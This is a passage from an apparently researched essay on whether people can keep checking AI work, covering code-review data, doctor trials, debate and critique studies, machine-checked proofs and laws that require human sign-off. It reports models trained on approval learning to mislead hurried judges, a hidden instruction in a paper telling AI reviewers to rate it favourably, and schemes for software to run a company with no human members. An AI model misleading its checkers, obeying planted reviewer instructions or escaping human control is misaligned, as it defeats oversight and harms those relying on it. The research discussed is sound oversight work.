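| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
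| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company's total amount of human checking rose even though the shares fell. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards. If the percentages apply to the same periods, the number that received any human review rose from 89 to about 211, and the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. But the number with no human review rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

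Most of the extra human work was brief. A typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without a comment. Developers review code as part of a salaried job, so a heavier load doesn't automatically raise their pay.

Pull requests that the company attributed to AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. He and his colleagues interpret this as a sign that reviewers had become a bottleneck, though the AI pull requests may also have involved harder changes.

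Cost may help explain why the company relied so heavily on automated review. By April 2026 it was spending $856 a month per developer on one AI tool, or about $19 per pull request. A reviewer who costs $100 an hour would add another $19 in less than 12 minutes. So human review was probably a substantial part of the cost of each change, and the company could avoid much of that cost by letting software approve the code.

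The study found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly. Someone who submitted an AI-written change was no more likely to submit a bug fix within two weeks than a new feature. These measures are rough and miss security holes that nobody has found, failures that appear months later, and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain.

The stable quality could mean that the damage has yet to appear, as Catalini and colleagues would expect. It could also mean that much of the earlier human review caught very little. If so, the company stopped paying for some checks because they weren't worth much, and demand for them probably wouldn't return.

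### Review in open-source software

The evidence from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change, is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 collections of AI-related code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI use, roughly the same share as in early 2024. For pull requests with traces of AI use, the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower.

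Weighting the results by contributor removes that difference, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. The review rate fell below 30% among what the study calls fleet operators, who apparently run many agents. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before they had such tools, so AI does not explain all of the difference. The traces also miss some AI use, so a few of the pull requests counted as human probably contain AI-written code.

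*On Autopilot?* (2026) found less checking. In the projects it studied, most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. About two-thirds came from contributors with no ownership of the code they were changing. Contributors with little ownership got approval faster and with less scrutiny than the projects' core members, although their work might seem to need more checking. The pull requests they wrote with AI often closed within a day. He and colleagues, by contrast, found that AI-written changes took longer.

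The two studies covered different projects and used different methods, so their results don't necessarily conflict. A reviewer with too much work can delay some of it or approve it without checking it properly, and the company in He and colleagues' study did some of both.

### How much of the argument follows from the definitions

These studies support the claim that AI can produce work faster than people can check it, at least in software. They do not show that checking will remain a human job. In Catalini and colleagues' model, part of that conclusion follows from how they define checking.

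In the model, once a computer can measure whether an output is correct, for example by running a test, the check counts as execution, which AI can do, and no longer as human verification. By definition, people are left to check whatever nobody has yet found a way to measure. This is true whether they do half of all checking or almost none. To predict how much work will be left, the model would need an estimate of how quickly new tests, sensors and records will make results measurable.

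It has no such estimate, because Catalini and colleagues have not calibrated the model, or set its values from data. They don't measure the experience of real workers, the feedback delay of real tasks or how much firms will pay for checks. In the core model, they take the wage and the verification budget as given instead of calculating how supply and demand would set them. They offer only a sketch of why verifiers' wages should rise. The formulas explain how scarcity could affect checkers, but they can't be used to predict what a checker will earn in 2030.

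The formula for the cost of verification also multiplies the wage by the whole feedback delay, although the expert may work for only part of it. An expert might read the complex contract in two hours and spend the remaining 38 on other work. At $300 an hour, the reading would cost $600, within the buyer's $1,000 budget. Catalini and colleagues reply that the buyer is also paying the expert to take responsibility until the result is known. But a buyer who wants only a careful reading can pay much less, so the model may overestimate how often firms will skip checks altogether.

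The formula also omits the number of outputs. A task counts as verifiable if a firm can afford one check, whether AI does the task ten times a day or ten million. Yet the main argument is that AI will produce too much for people to check, as happened at He and colleagues' software company. More output would affect the verifiable share if it raised checkers' wages, but the core model holds those wages fixed.

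The model may also overstate the losses from leaving AI work unchecked. It assumes that unverified AI work has no productive value and that some of it does harm. In He and colleagues' study, about a third of changes had no human review, and the company kept using them. Many had passed an automated check, but that would count as verification in the model only if the check measured what the company wanted. A firm that finds its unchecked AI work good enough will have less reason to pay for human checks than the model implies.

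Catalini and colleagues themselves doubt that the human advantage will last. They call it "precarious" and argue that sensors, simulations and data from the checkers' own corrections will steadily turn human judgment into something computers can measure. As AI improves, they expect the remaining value to go to an ever smaller group of exceptional experts. Checking could therefore stay scarce and well paid for some time without employing many people. Even those experts could sell their checking only while they could still recognise the mistakes of systems more capable than themselves.

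## Evidence on whether people can check systems stronger than themselves

Chess players have worked with machines stronger than themselves for longer than most other experts have. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov later wrote that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

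Freestyle chess tournaments, which began in 2005, were open to people, engines and any combination of the two. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first with engines running on ordinary computers. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also had engines, and Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer, was eliminated earlier. Kasparov credited their success to how they directed the engines, making them search important positions more deeply.

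Kevin Kelly reports in *The Inevitable* (2016) that teams of humans and chess engines won 53 games in a 2014 tournament, while engines playing alone won 42. In a similar event in 2017, an engine reportedly came first and the best team with a human in it came third. If so, human help stopped making a difference between 17 and 20 years after Deep Blue's victory.

The evidence for that date is thin. It comes from a few online events in which the players chose their own engines and computers, so a team may have won because its computer was faster. A better test would match an engine against the same engine with a human adviser, on identical computers, over hundreds of games, but nobody seems to have published one. Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines, can't settle the question because nearly all top-level games now end in draws. The results would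 look much the same whether or not the people contributed.

### Human and AI teams in experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. The table gives average differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results spread. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

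| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than alone, but when the AI was better than they were, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people alone got 81% right, AI got 73% and the two together got 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55%, AI got 73% and the two together got 69%. A website that hired those people to check the AI's verdicts would have ended up with less accurate ones.

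A person who knows a subject better than the AI can tell when to overrule it, but someone who knows less may overrule it when it is right or accept its answer when it is wrong. If this pattern holds, progress in AI will keep moving tasks from the third row of the table to the fourth.

The experiments are old by the standards of AI, and most involved choosing between a few options. Only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creating something, such as a text or an image. Teams did better on those tasks, but the gain was so small and uncertain that it could have been due to chance.

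### Trials with doctors

The participants in many of those experiments were not experts, so trials with doctors are a harder test. In a 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose, and half of them could use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, the others scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Many doctors therefore had access to a system that diagnosed better than they did, but gained almost nothing from it. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because the researchers wrote its instructions carefully and someone had already selected the relevant facts about each patient.

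A second trial by Goh and colleagues, published in 2025, had 92 doctors decide how to treat patients. This time access to GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points, either because the doctors had learned to use the tool or because the task suited it better. But doctors with GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, so they still added nothing measurable.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether doctors catch an AI's mistakes, which neither of those trials did. They studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Half received sound advice from a language model on six cases, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored 85% and the second 73%. The doctors knew that such models make mistakes, and they could ignore the advice.

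The best evidence from ordinary practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read every scan. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk, and only those with the highest scores went to a second radiologist. Screening detected 29% more cancers in this group, with 44% fewer readings by radiologists. In results published in 2026, cancers found between screenings were no more common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 in the control group.

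In MASAI, a radiologist still read every scan, but the total number of readings fell by almost half. The trial had no group that relied on AI alone, so it can't show how much the remaining radiologist contributed, though the law may require one either way.

AI can also check people's work. In a 2025 study of clinics in Nairobi, software built on an OpenAI model read clinicians' notes during visits and warned them of possible mistakes. Clinicians who had the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI helped run the study and has an interest in the result. In this arrangement, the clinic pays clinicians to see patients and pays for software to check the clinicians' work.

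Relying on AI may also weaken the skill a checker needs. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where experienced doctors began using AI to look for precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Within a few months, the doctors found growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

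### When a check is easier than the work

A person can sometimes check an answer they could never have found. Finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051 takes 23 divisions by trying the prime numbers in order, but confirming the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. With numbers of several hundred digits, the search can be too hard for any computer on Earth, while the multiplication still takes a moment. Solved sudokus and fully written-out proofs are also easier to check than to produce. The solver's skill and honesty don't matter, because each step either follows the rules or breaks them.

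Long-term forecasts have no such shortcut. Suppose an AI gives a 70% chance that a bridge will need replacing by 2046. The owner has to wait 20 years for the outcome, and even then a single bridge can't show whether 70% was a better estimate than 60%. The owner would need about 180 such forecasts to have a good chance of telling whether they come true 70% or 60% of the time. An engineer could check the AI's measurements and assumptions today, but that tests whether its reasoning is plausible, and the AI may already be better than the engineer at plausible reasoning.

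Most paid work lies between the two. A person can look up every case that a legal brief cites, but judging whether it makes the best available argument takes about as much skill as writing the brief.

### Debate and AI-written critiques

Researchers have tried to make hard outputs easier to check by having AI systems point out each other's mistakes. They usually test this by putting the judge at a disadvantage. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used questions about short stories that the judge could not read. Two copies of a language model that had read the story argued for different answers, and software marked which of their quotations from it were genuine. Debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges, and from 48% to 76% for weaker language models acting as judges. Judges also became more accurate when the debaters were more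 persuasive, which suggests that the truth was easier to argue for.

These judges lacked the story, though, and a genuine quotation partly supplies it. Someone judging a stronger AI may have all the facts and still not follow the argument. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) included tasks of that kind, such as mathematics and programming, with weaker models as the judges. Debate helped when the judge could not see the text. On the other tasks the results were mixed, and judges often did about as well without any debate. An earlier OpenAI project, in which people debated physics problems, found that debate can fail when a dishonest debater builds a long argument and the honest one knows it is wrong but cannot say where.

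Written criticism has had some success in programming. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a model, CriticGPT, to find errors in code that ChatGPT had written. It caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code, and for naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. People were still worth paying in this experiment, but for rejecting false alarms rather than finding errors.

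Training can also make a model harder to check. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on human approval, as developers commonly do, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The training barely improved the answers, but the rate at which people accepted wrong ones rose by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming tasks. The models had learned to give wrong answers that hurried readers accept, although nobody had told them to deceive anyone.

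Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how quickly checking fails as the gap in ability grows. They had weaker language models try to oversee stronger ones in four games, and rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%. They then used the results to calculate how well a chain of overseers, each checking a model slightly stronger than itself, would do across a total gap of 400 points.

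| Game | Overseer's success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (find the hidden culprit in a group) | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code (find a deliberate flaw in a program) | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Success fell further when the system at the top of the chain was stronger. All the players were language models, so the figures don't predict how people would do. If a chain like this worked, a person would check only the weakest model, and the buyer would get the other checks from AI.

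### Whether AI checkers share the blind spots of the AI they check

A person could be worth hiring even if an AI checker were better, provided the person makes different mistakes. Suppose an AI checker catches 80 of the 100 errors in another AI's outputs. A second checker that was equally good but made unrelated mistakes would catch 16 of the remaining 20, while a second copy of the first checker might catch none. In that case, a person who caught 10 of those 20 would be more useful than the second copy, even if the person caught fewer of the 100 errors overall.

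But that person would be expensive. If the AI checker raised no false alarms, it would pass 920 outputs, and the person would have to read them all to find ten errors. At $5 a reading, each error would cost $460 to find. Buyers would pay that to find an error in a drug dose but not in a product description.

How much the person adds therefore depends on how closely AI systems' errors match. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. The more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that errors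 become more alike as models improve, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

These measurements probably overstate the problem somewhat. If the answer key is wrong, good models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong, and some wrong options mislead people as well as models. Agreement on an exam also doesn't show how often a model would miss another's mistake when asked to look for one.

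Some blind spots are also easy to remove. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui tested 14 language models on errors they could fix in a user's message. The models failed to fix 64.5% of the same errors in their own output, even though they had the knowledge to do so. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference.

Other weaknesses affect AI reviewers but hardly affect people. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a scientific paper in which someone had hidden an instruction to AI reviewers to give a favourable verdict. The instruction was inside a graph, in tiny letters of the same colour as the graph. Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found it by searching for such messages. The same trick could work on every copy of a vulnerable model. Once people know about it, though, software can search for hidden text too.

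There is some direct evidence that people and AI make different mistakes. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller et al., 2025) combined more than 40,000 diagnoses by doctors with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors often had the right answer when the models did not.

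This result may differ from that of Goh and colleagues' first trial, in which doctors added nothing, because the doctors in Zöller and colleagues' study never saw the models' answers. A formula combined the doctors' answers with the models'. People may be most useful as checkers when they reach their own conclusion first, but that means doing the whole job again, which costs the buyer more than having someone read and approve the AI's answer. The study's five models were also well behind those of late 2026, and as models improve, there will be fewer cases that only the doctors get right.

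### How often AI research agents need help

AI companies have their own experts, so their research is a good place to look for checks that people can still do. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by September it had built what it calls an automated research intern. The system does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and choose what to work on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person to intervene.

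That figure, which OpenAI measured itself, covers only tasks that ended well. It could include anything from a one-line clarification to the rescue of a failed experiment. It shows that people could still recognize the system's need for help often enough to bring those tasks to a good end, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes they overlooked.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

AI systems have recently produced mathematics faster than experts can read it. In February 2026, OpenAI tried one of its models on ten research problems and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems.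 OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Even at one working week per group, one expert would need more than seven years to read them all.

Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can confirm that every step follows from the ones before. If a Lean proof passes, nobody has to check the steps. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to the repository. For the rest, readers depend on a written argument that may be wrong.

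Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more. It is unclear who noticed the error first. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

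Review has been slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. At the end of November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals, which may mean that few errors remain or that few people have looked. Some manuscripts are barely readable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. The same mathematician asked ChatGPT about a high-profile result, which it called "a serious hallucination". Nobody has established whether ChatGPT was right, so an expert would have to check its verdict too.

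### What a machine-checked proof leaves for people

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to judge whether that statement matches what mathematicians meant. The Lean community's chat archive contains a simple example from 2022. OpenAI had published a computer-generated proof of a school algebra problem about two functions, f and g. A reader noticed that a formula meant to define g had f in its place, so the proof was valid but solved a different, much easier problem. Student contractors hired by OpenAI to translate the problems into Lean had made the mistake, so people can get the formal statement wrong too.

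The same difficulty arose with OpenAI's most famous result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid motion, which it announced in September. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to translate it into Lean and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the Lean code with the written paper and found an estimate that is stronger in the paper than in the code, so verifying the code doesn't guarantee that the paper is right. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen nevertheless thinks the code contains a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

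Comparing the code with the paper took expert work, but AI may soon do more of it. Hansen's team described their concern about the estimate to a version of ChatGPT, and its answer supported them. People would still have to say what the original question meant, but that is a much smaller job than checking the proof, because a theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof. The definitions behind the statement also need careful checking, and few people can read both Lean and advanced mathematics.

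Checking a proof gets harder when the question comes from outside mathematics. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics. A committee of five physicists held back the 1,147-page proof for about a month while they examined it. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, writes that their assessments mainly check whether the Lean code agrees with the claims in words. Woit is a hostile critic who calls the announcement a publicity stunt, but he raises one objection that Lean can't settle, because Lean can confirm every line of a proof about a mathematical object without showing that the object is the one physicists care about. OpenAI described part of the material as a completion of the Standard Model, physicists' theory of the known particles, and Woit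 points out that this part contains no Higgs field, which is essential to that theory.

People also judge whether a correct result is new. In August, OpenAI's model Astra produced a theorem that experts found less original than it first appeared. Scientific American reported that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. A model with good access to past papers could probably compare new results with earlier work itself. Deciding which results deserve attention depends more on what mathematicians want to understand, so demand for that judgment may last as long as people do mathematics for one another.

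The backlog has not yet created much of a market. Mathematicians traditionally review each other's papers for free, so a shortage of reviewers causes delays before it raises pay. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding major AI results. Infobae reports that the Association for Human Mathematics has asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, so some reviewers may refuse to take part.

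As OpenAI adds more Lean proofs, it will have less need for people to check individual steps, but it may still need someone to answer for the results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents proofs released in August, states that AI generated the arguments and that the company's staff "take responsibility for their correctness".

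## Signatures, licences and consent that only people can give

OpenAI's staff can take responsibility for a proof that none of them could have written. They put their names to it so that other people can hold them to account, and a model would not provide that accountability merely by being better at mathematics. An AI system may need several things of this kind from people even if it does the underlying work better than they do.

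One thing people could sell to AI systems is legal standing, the recognised capacity to own property, sign contracts, hold a licence, sue and be sued. A landlord wants a tenant they can sue if the rent stops. They couldn't sue the AI system Luna, so Andon Labs' founders signed the lease on its shop, and it didn't matter whether they understood leases better than Luna did.

Someone also has to be liable when things go wrong. A surgeon who operates on the wrong knee can lose money, a licence and, in extreme cases, their freedom. Software has none of these to lose, so an injured patient needs a person or a company to sue. Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about fares, and the airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answers. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

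An AI system may also need approval that other people accept as legitimate. Jurors usually know less law than the judge, but the public accepts a conviction partly because a group of ordinary people agreed to it. A patient's consent to surgery counts because it comes from the patient, so even a perfect prediction of the patient's answer could not replace it.

Ordinary business can be done with few human signatures. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every American state has adopted, allows software to form a contract for the person or company it acts for, even if no person reviewed the terms. Only that person or company needs legal standing. One person could therefore sign the papers that create a company, and its AI agents could then make thousands of contracts without anyone else signing.

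### Laws that require a person or an independent body

The European Union's AI Act has rules for "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that screen job applicants or score people's credit. Under Article 14, developers must design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires whoever uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

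Neither article requires a person to approve every decision. The Act comes closest in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. Most high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

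California has gone further on discipline and dismissal. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) explains that from 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system for either decision. If they rely on it primarily, they must have a person corroborate the decision from the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews. Luna's recommendation to dismiss a worker who was often late would need this kind of check. In an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, software reports chronic absence but the employee's file shows protected leave, so the employer could not use the software's output as grounds for dismissal.

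The law creates work for people, but perhaps not much. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) notes that a broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors. The civil penalty is also small, at $500 per violation according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). If a review costs $60, an employer who considered only that penalty would save money by skipping reviews whenever the chance of a fine was below 12%. Unions can also waive the law in a collective agreement, so they could in effect sell employers an exemption in return for higher pay.

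Other new Californian laws protect work that already requires a licence. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that AB 1979 prohibits hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. SB 574, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bars lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI. Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers’ Use Of Generative AI* (2026) points out that SB 574 defines neither "delegate" nor "the practice of law", so it is unclear how much the AI may do.

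One part of SB 574 is more exact, requiring the responsible lawyer to personally verify every citation in a court filing, even if software would do it more reliably. If a brief cites 30 cases and each takes five minutes to check, a lawyer who charges $400 an hour would earn $1,000 for two and a half hours of work. The rule guarantees that this work exists, but the rate depends on how many other licensed lawyers want the job.

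The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers of the most advanced models to hire a third party every year, starting in 2028, to audit their compliance with the Act's safety rules. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of such models. The report must list the personnel involved and carry the lead auditor's signature. But the Act doesn't require people to carry out each inspection, so an auditing firm could use AI for much of the work.

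| Law | Starts | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | December 2027 or August 2028 | People who can oversee the system, though not necessarily each decision |
| California SB 947 | July 2027 | A person who corroborates each dismissal or disciplinary decision based primarily on software |
| California SB 574 | January 2027 | A licensed lawyer, or the arbitrator in a private dispute |
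| Illinois SB 315 | January 2028 | An independent auditing body, with a lead auditor who signs |

The Illinois audits will employ few people, because they cover only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Similar laws elsewhere would add work, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

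### A company with no human members

Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. But companies are legal persons, and the law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that software could use a company to acquire much the same powers as a legal person.

His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a common type of American business whose owners are called members:

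1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person writes an operating agreement that commits the company to act on the software's decisions.
3. The person gives the company money or other property.
4. The person leaves, and the company carries on without members.

The company could still own property and make contracts, and the software would decide what the company did. Laws like Idaho's might not prevent this, because the software itself would own nothing. Under a widely used model law, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without a member, but Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override that rule. Another version of this arrangement avoids the rule by having two companies own each other.

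Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written about AI regulation, doubts that courts would accept this reading. Legislators wrote flexible rules for LLCs to help business owners arrange their affairs, and a judge could decide that those rules were not meant for an LLC without owners. A court could also hold the founder responsible for harm the software caused. No court appears to have ruled on such a company.

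American banks generally have to identify a person who controls a company before opening an account for it, and a British company must have at least one human director. An AI-run company that needed an American bank account or a British subsidiary would therefore generally have to find a person willing to be named.

If Bayern is right, an AI system could have money that no member of the company could take back, and the hypothetical buyer with its own property would be much closer to existing. The system would also need to buy fewer human signatures. The founder would sign at the start, and after that the company would need people only for licences, bank forms and other tasks that the law reserves for them.

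### Signatories in name only

Where a law requires a person's name but no real work, the name can be cheap to buy. A British government review in 1998 found that the 575 or so residents of Sark, an island in the English Channel, might hold about 15,000 company directorships between them. It also found that three residents appeared to hold at least 1,600 each, which would leave at most 18 seconds for each company in an eight-hour day. People elsewhere ran the companies and paid the islanders to be directors on paper.

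AI-run companies could hire directors in the same way. Almost any adult can be a director, so the fee would be low. A doctor's or engineer's signature would cost more, because fewer people have the licence and they could lose it by signing carelessly.

Courts can refuse to treat a decision as human when a person makes it in name only. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German agency, calculates credit scores that banks use when deciding whether to lend. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing such a score can itself count as the automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it, so a bank employee's formal decision may not avoid the restriction. In California, National Law Review notes, SB 947 leaves "primarily relies" undefined, so courts there will probably have to decide how much reliance counts.

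Companies can also move to places with easier rules. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki argued that governments compete for company registration fees, which makes it hard to keep software-controlled companies out. One permissive jurisdiction may be enough, because others usually recognise companies formed there. In 2021 Wyoming began to allow algorithms to manage LLCs, though these LLCs still have members.

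Competition between jurisdictions is weaker when a rule depends on where the customer or worker is. A company registered in Wyoming still needs a licensed doctor to treat patients in California, and the EU's AI Act applies to systems used in the EU wherever their developer is based. So a requirement for a company director's signature is easier to avoid than one for a local professional's.

### Being paid to accept liability

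Catalini and colleagues expect one of the main jobs left for people to be what they call liability underwriting, in which an expert checks an AI system's work and agrees to be the named party responsible if it fails. They argue that a person can offer a professional licence, a fiduciary duty and something personal to lose, which "capital and energy cannot".

An engineer's signature on a design combines an inspection with a promise to pay if the design fails, and a buyer could purchase the two separately. Suppose an AI system designs footbridges, and one design in 1,000 fails and causes $10 million of damage. The expected loss is $10,000 per design. An engineer with $1 million in assets could pay for only a tenth of the damage, so her promise is worth at most $1,000 per design. If her inspection catches half of the bad designs, it reduces the expected loss by $5,000, no matter who has agreed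 to pay for failures.

An insurer can make a much better promise. If it covers 10,000 designs that fail independently, it can expect about ten failures and could charge slightly more than $10,000 per design. It might offer a discount of up to $5,000 for designs the engineer has inspected. She would then earn money for checking the designs rather than for promising to pay.

Catalini and colleagues themselves describe ways to replace the individual's promise. Firms that run AI agents could set up their own insurance units, since they can watch the agents and notice problems early. They could also share what they observe with traditional insurers. In February 2026, for example, ElevenLabs launched an insured AI voice agent after a certification process that included simulated attacks. An AI-run business could instead deposit money for customers to claim if it breaks a contract. A $50,000 deposit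 costs $2,500 a year at 5% interest, or $2.50 per job for a business that does 1,000 jobs a year.

Insurance works less well if many failures have the same cause. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the bridge-designing model has a flaw that ruins all 10,000 designs. The expected number of failures is still ten, but the bill could be $100 billion, so no ordinary insurer would cover it in full. Insurers might then demand a check by a person or a different AI system whose mistakes are unlikely to match the model's.

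Money also can't replace the threat of prison or the loss of a licence. But governments can make a company answer for the work instead of an individual. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car will generally be immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. An authorised company will have to answer for that, and it must show that it has good repute and good financial standing. If governments did the same for medicine or engineering, buyers would no longer need to pay an individual to be responsible.

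### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a danger for anyone who sells this service. She argues that a person working with a complex automated system can take the blame for its failures, even with little control over what it did. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

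In 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking and relied on the operator behind the wheel to intervene. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had some control, since an attentive driver might have braked in time. But her job was to watch a machine that rarely needed intervention, and people are bad at staying alert in those conditions.

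A signatory should charge for this risk. Suppose someone approves 25,000 AI decisions a year, and one in 100,000 leads to a claim that costs them $200,000. Their expected loss is $50,000 a year, so a salary of $60,000 leaves them about $10,000 after that loss. They may not realise this when they take the job, because about three years in four would pass without a claim.

People with few assets could charge less for their signatures, because a claimant can't collect $200,000 from someone who doesn't have it. A company that only needs a signature therefore has a reason to hire the people least able to compensate victims. Laws can discourage this by keeping the company liable as well, or by requiring the signatory to have insurance.

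### Proof of personhood

Sometimes an AI agent only needs to show that it acts for a person. Websites limit free trials, tickets and votes to one per person, but software can create thousands of accounts that look human. Proof of personhood is a technical way to show that a distinct living person is behind an account or action.

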